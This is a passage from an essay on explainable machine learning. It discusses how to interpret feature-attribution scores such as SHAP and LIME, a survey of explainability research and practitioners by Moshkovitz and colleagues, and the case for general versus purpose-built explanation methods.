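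Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the original ones, with and without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation, so the gains from attribution sentences depend on the test. The reader in the main experiment was a language model, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely its predictions match what people would understand.

### Scores need an interpretation

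Rewording a score doesn't settle what it means. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean. SHAP reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers, much as a mean reduces a data set to one number. Such a summary is useful only if it is clear which ordinary question it answers, and they call this its interpretation. A counterfactual explanation has one, because it answers what would have to change to get a different prediction.

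Many feature attribution methods are meant to measure which features are important, but they give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

That argument does not rule out that one of the methods measures importance correctly. Bordt and colleagues say that one could defend such a claim by listing the properties that any measure of the concept must have and proving that only one formula has them. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values has this form, but it does not establish which game captures what people mean by importance.

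People can misinterpret a number even when it has a defined meaning. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, but even scientists often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues think that explanations are at least as complex as p-values and will mainly help experts, although anyone can understand a counterfactual. Dhar and colleagues are more hopeful that good presentation can make SHAP suitable for doctors. Bordt and colleagues seem closer to the truth, since many data scientists misunderstand SHAP charts.

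An interpretation also helps predict where a test result will hold. LIME fits a linear model close to the input, which would explain why its scores helped people say which way a prediction would move. The scores should therefore be less reliable where the linear model fits poorly. Without this interpretation, a designer would know only that LIME worked on the models Chen and colleagues tested.

### How researchers choose and check explanations now

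In *Position* (2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that researchers have developed explanation methods before deciding what the methods are for. They reviewed 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, using a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what the papers claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 11% formally defined their goal, 11% included a user study, and 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model being explained.

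The exact percentages are uncertain because Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the language model's roughly 12,000 answers and disagreed with three. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. But a modest error rate could not explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The paper calls them researchers and practitioners, but 24 of them worked in universities, so the survey provides little evidence about industry. Feature attribution was the most widely used type of method, chosen by 24 of the 34. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing their method. Of these reasons, 18 people said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said that rigorous research supported it. Only 4 had run a user study, and 15 said they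 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

The people surveyed also had different purposes. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust, 18 wanted to debug or improve a model, and only 3 mentioned complying with regulations. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainability aims to help people judge whether an automated decision is justified. One default method is unlikely to suit all of these purposes.

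Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that a paper on a new method define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, describe a real application, and evaluate the method with real users in that application. If trials are too expensive, they would accept automated measures, but only after someone has shown that the measure predicts how well people do the task. A designer shouldn't assume, for example, that more stable explanations are more useful.

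### The case for general methods

The most obvious objection to building a separate explanation for every purpose is the amount of work. Each one needs a new definition, new data and often a new trial, whereas anyone can run SHAP in a few lines of code. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the argument that quick, informal methods give practitioners useful insights now, while foundations may take years. They reply that neglecting the foundations wastes more effort in the long run. Simulated users and direct tests also reduce the work of specialising. A general method takes work too, since each reader has to figure out what the scores mean for her decision.

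Another argument is that explanation research could develop as deep learning did, with successful methods first and theory later. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning's progress was clear because its predictions measurably improved, and that explanation research has no such sign of progress. This reply is convincing, and it supports choosing explanations for a stated purpose, because one can't measure whether explanations are improving without deciding what they should improve.

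Specialisation could also make results harder to compare. If every hospital designed its own explanations, researchers could not easily combine their findings, whereas they can report a standard score in every paper. But general methods haven't achieved much standardisation so far. The people in the survey mentioned feature attribution methods 24 times and named 16 different ones. Even two studies that use SHAP may use different value functions. A shared task with a shared measure of success would allow a more useful comparison, because researchers could rank a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and no explanation on the same scale.

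Reports from satisfied users are better evidence for general tools. In the survey, 15 people said their explanation method had helped significantly with their goals, and another 11 said it had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who liked explanations may have been more likely to respond, and that enthusiastic users sometimes misunderstand the tools. The fraud analysts also became more confident without making better decisions. But many of the people in the survey were exploring data or debugging, where a misleading score may waste only the time it takes to check. A tool that is often wrong can still be worth using for that work, but it is much less suitable for a doctor who has to act on the chart straight away.

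The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can foresee every use of an explanation. A lender that gives applicants only responsiveness scores may later face a discrimination complaint, for which a full list of SHAP scores would be more useful. But the list might not answer the new question either, because someone chose its baseline and value function for another purpose. The lender would be better prepared if it kept the model, the applicants' data and a record of how it built the model, so that an investigator could test the model directly.
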